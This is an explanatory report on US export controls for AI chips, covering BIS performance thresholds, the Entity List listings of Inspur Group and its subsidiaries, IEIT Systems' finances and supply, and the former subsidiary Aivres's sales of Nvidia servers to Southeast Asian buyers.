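# Inspur and US export controls on AI chips: effects and workarounds

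## What did the US rules forbid Inspur to buy?

Inspur is a Chinese manufacturer of servers, the computers used in data centres, and is based in Jinan, Shandong. Its servers do much of China's artificial intelligence work and have long depended on processors that American companies design. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has limited the chips that anyone may send to China. Since March 2023, it has also kept Inspur's parent company on a trade blacklist. Over the same years, Aivres, a Californian server maker that used to be Inspur's American subsidiary, kept buying Nvidia's best chips.

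When it was blacklisted, Inspur was the world's third-largest server maker and China's largest, according to the trade news site Data Center Dynamics. It sold to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and China Mobile. Inspur builds its servers around processors from other firms, mainly Intel and Nvidia. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the standard hardware for training AI models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Inspur and 27 other Chinese entities added to U.S. trade blacklist*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Nvidia was Inspur's second-largest supplier in 2019, with nearly 8 per cent of its purchases. Inspur has not disclosed its top suppliers since then. The 2019 figure predates the boom in large language models, so it probably understates what Inspur stood to lose.

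"Inspur" is the name of several companies, and US law treated them differently. The parent is Inspur Group Co., Ltd. Its subsidiary Inspur Electronic Information Industry Co., Ltd., which is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange and also uses the English name IEIT Systems, runs the server business. The group has other subsidiaries in Beijing, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and a software company. An order for GPUs would presumably come from IEIT Systems or a related trading company, not the parent.

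Earlier US measures against Inspur did not restrict what it could buy. In 2020 the Defense Department put the company on a list of firms with links to the Chinese military, and Intel briefly stopped shipping to it. Intel resumed once it was clear that the list carried no sanctions, Data Center Dynamics reported. A year later President Biden barred Americans from investing in Inspur but did not restrict chip sales to it.

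### Controls on products and controls on buyers

Two kinds of restriction did affect purchases. Under the chip rules, BIS sets technical limits, and a chip that reaches them needs an export licence for China whoever the customer is. The Entity List names particular organisations, and BIS can require a licence to send them anything under its jurisdiction, even an ordinary processor or network card.

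So a chip that was legal to sell to China in general could still need a licence for sale to Inspur Group. Companies not on the Entity List could buy chips freely, but only within the technical limits.

### The limits of October 2022

The first chip limits came on 7 October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip had to reach two of them before the control applied. One concerned computing power, which BIS measured by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions (TOPS), by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

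score = TOPS × bit length, with the limit at 4,800

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting a different number format. The other limit was a total transfer rate between chips of 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting traffic in both directions. Link speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results.

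The rules narrowly covered the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU before the H100. Nvidia's *A100 datasheet* gives 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. The score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4 per cent above its limit, and the link speed is exactly at its own limit. BIS seems to have set the limits to cover this chip.

Nvidia lists the successor, the H100, at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure assumes the chip is skipping over zeros in suitably prepared data, which doubles its nominal speed. BIS counts only the undoubled ("dense") rate, which is 989.5 trillion. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a score of about 15,832, more than three times the limit.

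BIS required a licence to export chips over both limits to China and reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. The rule also covered computers and circuit boards containing such chips, so Inspur could not avoid it by importing finished servers. A separate provision covered chips that the seller knew were for supercomputers in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 quadrillion double-precision operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. Going by Nvidia's peak figures, a little over 5,000 A100s would reach that speed.

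The rules covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to bring a chip below just one. China had supplied 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2022 financial year, according to TechNode's *GPU giant Nvidia offers A800 for Chinese clients* (2022). By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links and the same computing score of 4,992. Nvidia's datasheet for the workstation version lists the link speed as 400 gigabytes a second. BIS had also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes a second, but an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the test. Nvidia later made the same change to the H100 and sold the result as the H800.

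### The limits of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded within a year that chips below its limits could train AI models nearly as well as chips above them. *BIS 2023 Update Explainer*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that BIS dropped the link-speed test, around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, replaced the test with two measures.

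Total processing performance (TPP) is the old computing score with a tidier definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed listed on a datasheet, and the A100's TPP is still 4,992. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors.

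The density test is meant to stop a buyer who cannot get one chip scoring 4,800 from ordering three that score 1,600 each and connecting them. A chip that scores 1,600 on a small die of 250 square millimetres has a density of 6.4 and falls under the control. A chip with the same score on 600 square millimetres has a density of 2.7 and does not, but it uses far more silicon for the same work.

BIS then set an upper and a lower tier. A data-centre chip belongs to the upper tier if it has either

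- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

It belongs to the lower tier if it has either

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Exporters need a licence for upper-tier data-centre chips, with a presumption of denial for China. BIS created an exception for lower-tier chips that let exporters ship if they notified it in advance and it did not object within 25 days. The exception does not override the Entity List, so exporters could not use it for sales to Inspur Group.

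The slower links of the A800 and H800 no longer exempted them from the controls. Their scores of 4,992 and about 15,832 put them in the same upper tier as the chips they were based on.

Nvidia's answer was the H20, a cut-down H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a TPP of 2,368. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reports a density of 2.9, against 19.4 for the H100. (TweakTown labels the unit as teraflops per die, but the numbers work only as TPP per square millimetre, on a die of about 815.)

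The H20's TPP of 2,368 is well below the upper tier's threshold of 4,800, and its density is too low for that tier's other test. It narrowly escapes the lower tier's two tests, the first only because its TPP is 32 points under 2,400 and the second only because its density is 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*.

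| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Over | Over |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Under | Over |
| H100 | about 15,832 | 600 or more | Over | Over |
| H800 | about 15,832 | below 600 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Under | Under |

The H100 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20 by the measure BIS chose, but that measure did not include memory. The H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and can read it faster (4 terabytes a second against 3.35). The speed of running a trained language model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. SemiAnalysis estimated that one of the new chips for China would run language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100. The 2023 limits therefore restricted the hardware a company like Inspur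 could buy for training models much more than the hardware it could buy for running them.

### The Entity List and foreign-made goods

A committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides who goes on the Entity List. Its other members are the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The legal standard for listing is "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them.

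A listing applies to items "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. These include goods in the United States and goods of American origin wherever they are. Those two categories alone would leave out many server parts that factories outside the United States make. TSMC, for instance, manufactures Nvidia's GPUs in Taiwan.

The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by bringing a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction when two conditions hold. First, the item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. In practice nearly every advanced chip factory qualifies. The second condition concerns where the item is going, and it differs between versions of the rule. In the version BIS wrote for advanced chips in October 2022, the seller must know that the item is bound for China or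 will go into a computer or component bound for China. In the Entity List version, the seller must know that a company whose listing carries a particular footnote is a party to the sale or has another specified connection with the goods.

Lawyers compared Inspur's entry with that of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, because of the footnote. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created footnote 1 in 2020 to cut Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American tools. In October 2022 it added footnote 4, on the same principle, for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including most of the national supercomputing centres and Sugon, another server maker. BIS did so because many supercomputer parts depend on American technology but come from factories abroad, beyond the reach of ordinary export controls. An entry with footnote 4 therefore restricts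 suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea as well as those in California.

### The listing of Inspur Group in March 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) added Inspur Group to the Entity List, effective 2 March 2023, saying it had been "acquiring and attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items" in support of China's military modernisation. BIS used the same wording for five other organisations, including the processor designer Loongson and the AI company 4Paradigm, and did not say what Inspur had bought or for whom. It required a licence for all items subject to the regulations, with a presumption that applications would be denied, and attached footnote 4 to the listing.

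The listing restricted the company it named, Inspur Group, far more than the chip limits did. Inspur Group now needed a licence to buy even the most ordinary Intel processor, as well as the A800, which unlisted Chinese firms could still buy without one.

The entry, however, lists only two aliases, "Inspur Group" and "IGL", and one address, 1036 Langchao Road in Jinan. It does not name IEIT Systems or any other subsidiary. Under the rules at the time, BIS had to list a subsidiary separately for the restrictions to cover it, even if it had already listed the parent.

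The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written wider entries for other organisations. In the same document, it added nine aliases and nine addresses to the entry for the Beijing Institute of Technology to cover its research institutes in Chongqing, Shenzhen and other cities. When it put Huawei on the list in 2019, it named dozens of affiliates. Its chip rule of October 2023 extended the licence requirement to companies outside China whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The Entity List had no such general provision on ownership until the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extends a listing to companies that listed firms own by 50 per cent or more.

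Early press coverage tended to miss this distinction. Data Center Dynamics wrote that Inspur's relationships with its American suppliers would "have to be put on hold", and shares in IEIT Systems fell 10 per cent. Legally, IEIT Systems was still an ordinary Chinese customer. A supplier that did not know of a forbidden use, such as a supercomputer, could sell it A800s and H800s without a licence until 17 November 2023, and chips like the H20 after that date.

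IEIT Systems could not lawfully buy on behalf of its parent, Inspur Group. If the group was a party to the sale, for example as the end user, the Entity List restrictions applied no matter which company signed the order. Suppliers had some reason to ask whether the group was involved, because IEIT Systems also used the group's address at 1036 Langchao Road.

### The listing of six subsidiaries in March 2025

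That position lasted just over two years. On 25 March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 80 organisations from several countries to the Entity List, as it announced in *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). Six were subsidiaries of Inspur Group. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) names them as IEIT Systems, a similarly named company in Beijing, two companies in Hong Kong, the group's software company and Inspur Taiwan.

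BIS noted that the parent had been on the list since March 2023 and gave each subsidiary its own entry, which suggests that the first listing had not covered them. BIS also gave more specific grounds than before. It found that the six subsidiaries had contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, in particular by acquiring or trying to acquire American items for Chinese government or military projects. It again did not name any project or purchase.

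The terms were also stricter. BIS kept Footnote 4 and the licence requirement for all items from 2023, but replaced the presumption of denial with a policy of denial, which gives applicants less room to argue for a licence. It also took more care over names. The entry for IEIT Systems lists eight aliases and about twenty addresses. One alias, "Wave Electronic Information Industry", is a literal translation of *langchao*, Inspur's Chinese name, and others, such as "Incumber" and "Incubic", look machine-translated. BIS presumably wanted to match whatever might appear on a shipping document.

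Aivres was not among the six. Goods already on their way on 25 March 2025 could be delivered without a new licence until 24 April. New shipments to IEIT Systems needed a licence immediately, even for the H20, which was below the 2023 technical limits. In April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to any customer in China.

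## What happened to Inspur's chip supply inside China?

The March 2023 listing named only Inspur Group, but it also disrupted deliveries to the group's subsidiaries. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens said many of his clients in the chip industry had paused shipments to them while assessing the rules, according to *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China’s Inspur*, a Reuters story published by Free Malaysia Today. AMD, which makes both server processors and GPUs, said it was seeking clarification. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told an investor conference, "We will probably be working with other partners." She did not say whether Nvidia had stopped shipping to the subsidiaries.

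A Commerce Department spokesperson said the department was reviewing Inspur Group's entry and would update it "as appropriate", and called shipments to related companies a "red flag" because the goods might pass from an unlisted subsidiary to the listed parent. So a supplier could lawfully sell to IEIT Systems and still face a penalty if the chips ended up with Inspur Group.

Within days of the listing, IEIT Systems proposed moving its registered office from the address it shared with its parent, and shareholders approved the move on 28 March 2023, according to its annual report for 2024, *2024 年年度报告* (2025). The new office was elsewhere in Jinan, and the move did not change who owned the company.

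Suppliers in Taiwan seemed less worried. In DIGITIMES's *Supply chain braces for impact from Inspur blacklisting*, industry sources said that shipments were normal and the short-term impact would be limited. They expected American companies to apply for licences, as many had successfully done after the Huawei listing of 2019. But some Taiwanese firms relied heavily on Inspur. DIGITIMES expected it to account for 61.6 per cent of the 2023 shipments of MiTAC Computing Technology, a maker of server motherboards.

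### Sales between the two listings

In the two years between the listings, American companies could still sell IEIT Systems chips that were below the technical limits. This ended for the A800 and H800 on 23 October 2023, when the US government told Nvidia that the new limits applied to its data-centre chips immediately, weeks before they took effect generally. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing the next day. Sales of the H20 were possible from early 2024. The evidence of chip sales to IEIT Systems in this period comes from announcements and anonymous accounts, not shipment figures.

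Intel is the clearest case. In July 2023, four months after the listing, Intel and IEIT Systems announced an AI server built around Intel's Gaudi 2, a competitor to Nvidia's GPUs. They offered it to Chinese customers for training and running language models, as Liang reported in *Hit by GPU restrictions?* Intel is unlikely to have launched a joint product with a company it believed it could not supply, but the announcement does not prove that Intel delivered chips in quantity.

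The main evidence on Nvidia is *Nvidia preparing version of new flagship AI chip for Chinese market* (Potkin, 2024), a Reuters report from July 2024 that Nvidia was designing a chip for China from its new Blackwell series, provisionally called the B20. Two sources said that Nvidia would launch and distribute it with Inspur, "one of its major distributor partners in China". Shipments were to start in the second quarter of 2025. If the sources were right, Kress's "other partners" had not replaced Inspur.

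Inspur denied the Reuters story, saying it was not working with Nvidia to design a B20 chip, DIGITIMES reported. But Reuters had described a role in launching and distributing the chip, not in designing it, so this denial does not contradict the story's main claim.

Potkin cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would sell more than a million H20s in China in 2024, worth more than $12 billion. A major distributor would presumably have handled a good part of those sales, but the estimate does not break them down by buyer.

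When BIS listed the six subsidiaries in March 2025, Reuters could not immediately find out whether American companies had kept selling to them. Nvidia declined to comment and AMD did not immediately respond (*US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*).

### The slump of 2023

IEIT Systems' accounts provide indirect evidence about its chip supply. In July 2023 the company warned that its first-half profit would fall by 60 to 70 per cent. The profit warning, *2023 年半年度业绩预告* (2023), attributed this partly to a worldwide shortage of GPUs and related specialised chips. First-half revenue fell by 28.8 per cent to 24.8 billion yuan, and net profit fell by 66.7 per cent, according to Caixin's *Inspur Electronic Information Industry Co.,Ltd.’s Net Profit Dropped 66.7%* (2023).

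The warning did not mention American controls. GPUs were scarce everywhere that year because the success of ChatGPT had set off a rush to buy them. But Yang and Wang (2023) wrote in *津逮服务器盈利能力遭质疑 澜起科技“第二增长线”消退*, a China Securities Journal article, that the restricted supply of Nvidia's GPUs in China had further reduced server makers' shipments.

Demand for ordinary servers was weak as well. TrendForce's *2023 Server Shipment Forecast Downgraded to 5.94% YoY Decline* (2023) describes a sluggish start to the year in China, including at state-owned cloud companies. Yang and Wang reported that Montage Technology, a Chinese designer of server chips, lost more than half its revenue in the same six months and said its customers were using up old stock. A shortage of Nvidia GPUs cannot directly explain Montage's fall in revenue.

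The timing also makes the blacklist an unlikely main cause. IEIT Systems' revenue fell about 46 per cent year on year in the first quarter of 2023, but two months of that quarter had passed before the listing took effect. The decline narrowed to 12 per cent in the second quarter, and second-half revenue was about 18 per cent higher than a year earlier. Any pause by suppliers in March was therefore brief or too small to stop the recovery.

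### Growth from 2024

Revenue for the whole of 2023 was 65.9 billion yuan, 5 per cent less than in 2022. It rose 74 per cent in 2024 and 43 per cent in 2025, to 164.8 billion yuan (about $23 billion). The figures below come from IEIT Systems' 2024 annual report and its 2025 annual report (*2025 年年度报告*, 2026). Revenue per unit is revenue divided by the number of units sold.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) | Units sold (million) | Revenue per unit (yuan) | Inventories at year end (billion yuan) |
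|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 65.9 | 1.78 | 1.256 | 52,000 | 19.1 |
| 2024 | 114.8 | 2.29 | 1.258 | 91,000 | 40.6 |
| 2025 | 164.8 | 2.41 | 1.307 | 126,000 | 46.5 |

Inspur sold barely more machines in 2025 than in 2023, but its revenue per machine more than doubled. That fits a shift from ordinary servers to AI servers, which cost far more because they contain accelerator chips. Inspur could not have made that shift without access to such chips.

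The accounts do not show which chips these were, and revenue is a poor guide to that. Half of the growth in 2024 came from outside China, where revenue rose from 9.5 billion to 34.1 billion yuan. Domestic revenue rose by 43 per cent, compared with 74 per cent overall.

A server maker passes most of its revenue on to its suppliers. In 2025 IEIT Systems had a gross margin of only 4.5 per cent on servers, so about 95 yuan of every 100 it earned from them went on the cost of making them, mostly parts. If GPUs get more expensive, the server maker's revenue rises even if it gets no more computing power.

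Tighter controls can increase a server maker's revenue. By the TPP measure, a customer who can no longer buy H800s needs 6.7 H20s to replace each one. The customer may have to order more servers to do the same work, and the server maker would record the extra orders as growth.

Finally, a few customers dominate the business. The largest accounted for 39 per cent of sales in 2025, so a change in one customer's delivery dates can move total sales. The broker's note *存货支撑盈利改善，AI 算力驱动长期成长* (2026) attributes a 24 per cent fall in revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to the timing of deliveries. Profit rose by 31 per cent in the same quarter.

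Inventories are a somewhat better clue. They more than doubled in value during 2024, while the number of finished units in stock fell by 41 per cent, so most of the increase was probably in parts. If Inspur expected a wider blacklist, it had good reason to buy parts early. It also had more orders to fill, as advance payments from customers rose from 1.9 billion to 11.3 billion yuan over the year. The accounts do not show how much of the increase was due to each reason.

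### After the second listing

The March 2025 listing covered even the ordinary Intel and AMD processors that run most servers, and the China-wide licence requirement for the H20 followed three weeks later. IEIT Systems' revenue fell 29 per cent from the first quarter of 2025 to the second, but the first quarter had been exceptionally strong, and second-quarter revenue was still 36 per cent higher than a year earlier.

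Washington relented on the H20 in July 2025 and told Nvidia that it would grant licences. But at the end of that month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip, which Nvidia denied building, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Chen and Liu (2025), analysts at Kaiyuan Securities, judged in *存货和合同负债彰显下游高景气* that this affair was the main reason IEIT Systems' revenue fell 1.6 per cent in the third quarter.

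That is their inference, not the company's explanation, and they do not say where the H20s would have come from. By then, IEIT Systems could not lawfully receive new ones without a licence. If a boycott of the H20 hurt its sales, it must have been planning to build servers from chips it already held or to obtain more some other way.

It is also unclear how IEIT Systems kept getting ordinary processors. It produced 1.36 million units in 2025, 11 per cent more than in 2024, even though the new listing was in force for nine months of the year. The stock it held in January was worth only about three months of that year's cost of sales. Inventories had risen to 57.7 billion yuan by the end of September, according to Chen and Liu's figures, so the company was not running down its stock.

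So IEIT Systems kept receiving parts, but the accounts do not show whether it turned to Chinese processors, obtained licences or bought American parts through intermediaries. The 2025 annual report does not name the company's suppliers, but it discloses that one received a third of the company's spending on purchases, 53.8 billion yuan, and another received more than a quarter.

In the same report, the company warned investors that demand for AI had made some key materials scarce and that "some countries" were restricting trade. The warning did not mention the United States or the Entity List. The company promised to diversify its supply chain.

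By 2026 the company no longer complained of a shortage. IEIT Systems' *2026 年半年度业绩预告* (2026), its profit forecast for the first half of the year, credits better products and a stronger ability to secure supplies. Net profit for the first nine months rose 165 per cent to 3.93 billion yuan, while revenue rose only 7 per cent, as Wen (2026) reported in *未延续第二季度599%增速！服务器龙头浪潮信息Q3净利同比增43%，单季营收、净利环比也下滑*.

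Much of that profit may have had little to do with GPUs. *浪潮信息Q3利润环比下滑但盈利质量跃升* (2026), a summary of brokers' notes by the financial site CFi, attributes part of the second-quarter gain to parts that IEIT Systems bought before prices rose. It puts inventories at 118.7 billion yuan at the end of September 2026, roughly the cost of everything the company had sold in the previous nine months. Higher prices account for some of the increase, but the stock is still very large for a company under a near-total American embargo.

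A further relaxation of the chip rules did not help IEIT Systems. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming denial of applications to sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, and began reviewing them case by case. The change did not affect the Entity List, so applications to supply IEIT Systems still faced a policy of denial, and a Chinese cloud company with its own licence could not simply have the chips delivered to IEIT Systems for assembly. Beijing also restricted purchases of the H200 in early 2026, so even eligible Chinese buyers could not count on getting it.

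### Chinese-made chips

IEIT Systems began reducing its dependence on any one chip before the second listing. In 2024 it introduced servers that accept processors of several designs, and a machine that runs a language model of more than 100 billion parameters on four ordinary processors, without a GPU. Its software for building AI applications supported more than 20 kinds of chip, according to the 2024 annual report.

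In 2025 Inspur released two large systems based on Chinese AI chips. The SD200 links 64 of them so that they work as a single machine, a design known in China as a supernode. Linking many chips closely is a way to compensate for the weakness of each one. The company reported that the SD200 can hold a model of 4 trillion parameters and that it runs the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 at one token (a word or part of a word) every 7.3 milliseconds, or about 137 a second. It called this the fastest speed in China. The other system, the HC1000, connects more chips to serve many users at a cost below 1 yuan per million tokens.

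Both results come from the 2025 annual report and concern running already trained models. They are not evidence that IEIT Systems can replace Nvidia's chips for training, the use that the 2023 limits restricted most. The report does not name the makers of the Chinese chips in either system.

By autumn 2026 IEIT Systems was working with more than 20 Chinese AI chip designers, and its management software supported over 30 of their products, according to another summary of brokers' notes, CFi's *浪潮信息AI服务器高增 毛利率修复+超节点放量双驱动* (2026). The company was also raising 9 billion yuan from investors, partly to build supernode racks.

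It is less certain how many of these machines the company has delivered. CFi's *浪潮信息盈利拐点确立 全球化+超节点双轮驱动* (2026), from September, reports that the company supported large supernode deployments at ByteDance and Alibaba, but the site's late-October summary still places volume deliveries in the fourth quarter. IEIT Systems reports revenue by product and customer type, not by chipmaker, so its accounts do not show how much of its growth came from Chinese chips.

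## How did Aivres keep buying Nvidia's best chips?

Aivres was in California and BIS had not put it on the Entity List, so it could buy chips that IEIT Systems could not. When Nvidia sells chips to a Californian server maker for delivery there, the chips stay in the United States, so the sale needs no export licence. The export rules applied to Aivres only when it shipped finished servers abroad, and the large shipments that journalists have traced went to Southeast Asia.

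### From Inspur Systems to Aivres

IEIT Systems' annual report for 2022 included an American subsidiary called Inspur Systems. Maher writes in *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* that the subsidiary dropped the Inspur name in May 2023, two months after BIS listed its parent. The article reviews claims by Culper Research, a short seller, which profits when the shares it bets against fall. The New York Times later found that the renamed company, Aivres, had kept Inspur Systems' offices and staff, according to the Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror.

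IEIT Systems used the new name in its interim report of August 2023, which described Aivres Systems Inc. as a wholly owned American distribution unit, according to Asia Times. In December the House Committee on Foreign Affairs urged BIS to trace who owned sanctioned firms. The annual report for 2023, which IEIT Systems published the following April, no longer mentioned Aivres or any American operations. The timing suggests a connection, but it does not show why IEIT Systems left Aivres out.

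It is also unclear who has owned Aivres since then. Aivres does not disclose its owners, and the published accounts conflict:

- The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur held 33 per cent of Aivres, according to Asia Times.
- PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, which summarises the same investigation, has Inspur owning a third of Aivres's parent company.
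- Culper's version, as Maher relates it, is that IEIT Systems still owns all of Aivres and that Inspur Group owns about a third of IEIT Systems.
- Some Chinese commentators say that China Greatwall Technology Group, a state-owned company that is not on the Entity List, now controls Aivres completely. They cite no official announcement.

Culper's version would explain where the one-third figure came from. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 annual report, since a listed company would normally include a wholly owned subsidiary of this size in its accounts. The difference matters because IEIT Systems has been on the Entity List since March 2025. If Culper is right, a blacklisted company owns all of Aivres, whereas a 33 per cent Inspur stake would be below the 50 per cent threshold that BIS later set in the Affiliates Rule.

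Aivres's ownership was the subject of a legal dispute that ended in a settlement, without a ruling on who owned the company, according to China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article does not name the parties, but this may have been the lawsuit that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American server maker, brought against Inspur Group. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that HPE accused Inspur of infringing its server patents and violating US sanctions. HPE competes with Inspur and had a commercial interest in keeping Inspur's servers out of the US market.

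### Exports of $5.6 billion

The fullest account of Aivres's trade is a New York Times investigation published in September 2026. Its reporters examined thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, partly using data from ImportGenius, which compiles trade records. They also visited sites in California, China and Southeast Asia, and interviewed over a dozen people, including industry analysts, technology executives and current or former officials.

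Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to findings reported by Asia Times. This included more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The buyers were data centres and technology companies, some of which provided cloud computing to ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese firms.

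Eastern Mirror writes that the goods were then "diverted to China". Asia Times and the longer summary in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times instead say that most of this trade supplied data centres in Southeast Asia that Chinese companies used. Records of exports to Malaysia cannot show whether the machines stayed there. The $5.6 billion is therefore the value of what Aivres sent to the region, not an estimate of how much hardware reached China.

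Nvidia had listed Aivres as an "Elite" partner, and in May 2026 it named the company among more than 20 manufacturers starting full production of servers with its next generation of technology, according to Liberty Times. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026), published two months after the New York Times investigation, still described Nvidia as selling advanced chips to a Californian company that had changed its name after its Chinese parent was blacklisted.

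Nvidia reports revenue by the location of its customer's headquarters, so it records a sale to Aivres as American even if a Chinese company ends up using the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company was "100% out of China". This could be true of the customers Nvidia billed while Chinese firms were using large numbers of its newest chips outside China.

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times that the company does not support diversion, sells to well-known partners and works with them to ensure sales comply with US export controls. Inspur, Aivres, ByteDance and Alibaba did not reply to the newspaper's questions.

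### The 32 racks in Jakarta

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal traced a transaction that shows how the trade worked, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* gives the main steps. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, which built them into servers. Aivres then found a customer for Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, before Indosat had committed to buying anything. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care.

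INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Fudan representatives reportedly took part in the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract. Once it had INF Tech as a customer, Indosat bought 32 of Nvidia's GB200 racks from Aivres for about $100 million. Each rack is a cabinet of linked servers with 72 Blackwell chips, so the order included 2,304 chips and cost roughly $43,000 per chip, counting the other equipment.

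At that price, the $3 billion of Blackwell computers in the New York Times investigation would be about 960 racks, or 69,000 chips. This is a rough estimate, because Aivres sold other models and prices vary.

Accounts of the Wall Street Journal's report disagree on where the 32 racks went. According to Tom's Hardware, they were in place at Indosat's site in Jakarta by October 2025, and INF Tech rented their computing power. PC Gamer says they arrived on "Chinese shores" that month, and Asia Times also says the Journal reported that they were diverted into China.

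The Jakarta version is much more likely. PC Gamer itself reports that export lawyers considered the arrangement compatible with US rules, which they could hardly have done if the Blackwell racks had gone to Shanghai without a licence. Indosat, a telecommunications company, also found a long-term user before buying the servers, so it was probably planning to run them and rent them out. Its chief executive, Vikram Sinha, described business like INF Tech's as a service to foreign customers. "If it clears all the regulations, we support it," he said.

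On this reading, INF Tech had remote access to the chips, and there was no diversion. The export rules applied to the delivery of the racks to Indosat, an Indonesian company. Neither Indosat, INF Tech nor Fudan University was on the Entity List. INF Tech could send its data to Jakarta and get back a trained model without importing any chips. INF Tech told the Journal that it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Nvidia said that its compliance team had vetted its partners before they received any products.

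Aivres was reportedly preparing another deal of the same kind, worth 25 times as much as the Indosat order. A Malaysian operator was to buy Blackwell servers worth $2.5 billion from Aivres and lease them to ByteDance, according to a Wall Street Journal story of March 2026 that Maher cites.

The lawyers' opinion of the Jakarta deal does not cover everything Aivres did. US law also bars companies anywhere from buying restricted American technology on behalf of a blacklisted company. If Aivres had bought chips for Inspur, those purchases could have been illegal even though Aivres was in California. The two companies' shared history, offices and staff, and Inspur's reported stake in Aivres, are reasons to investigate whether this happened, but they do not show that Inspur ordered, paid for or received any of the chips. Even Culper does not claim that Aivres was operating illegally. By September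 2026, federal officials had begun looking into Aivres's business.

### Megaspeed

Aivres's largest known customer was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, soon bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, as The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company. Culper cites trade data showing that Aivres was the main supplier.

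Culper puts the trade much higher, at $4.6 billion of imports by Speedmatrix between December 2024 and January 2026, including $4.0 billion from Aivres. If the $4.0 billion figure and the New York Times total for Aivres are both right, one customer took about 70 per cent of what Aivres is known to have sent to Southeast Asia over nearly two years. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, also gives $4.6 billion for Megaspeed's imports, but for 2022 to 2025, so the scale of the trade is better established than its timing.

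It is less clear whose money Megaspeed was spending. According to Maher, Megaspeed's balance sheet grew from $33 million at the end of 2023 to $3.0 billion a year later. Nearly all the increase came from $2.9 billion in "refundable deposits" from a source Megaspeed did not name. Megaspeed passed the money to its subsidiaries, and Speedmatrix acquired about $1.9 billion of equipment in 2024, almost all of it servers.

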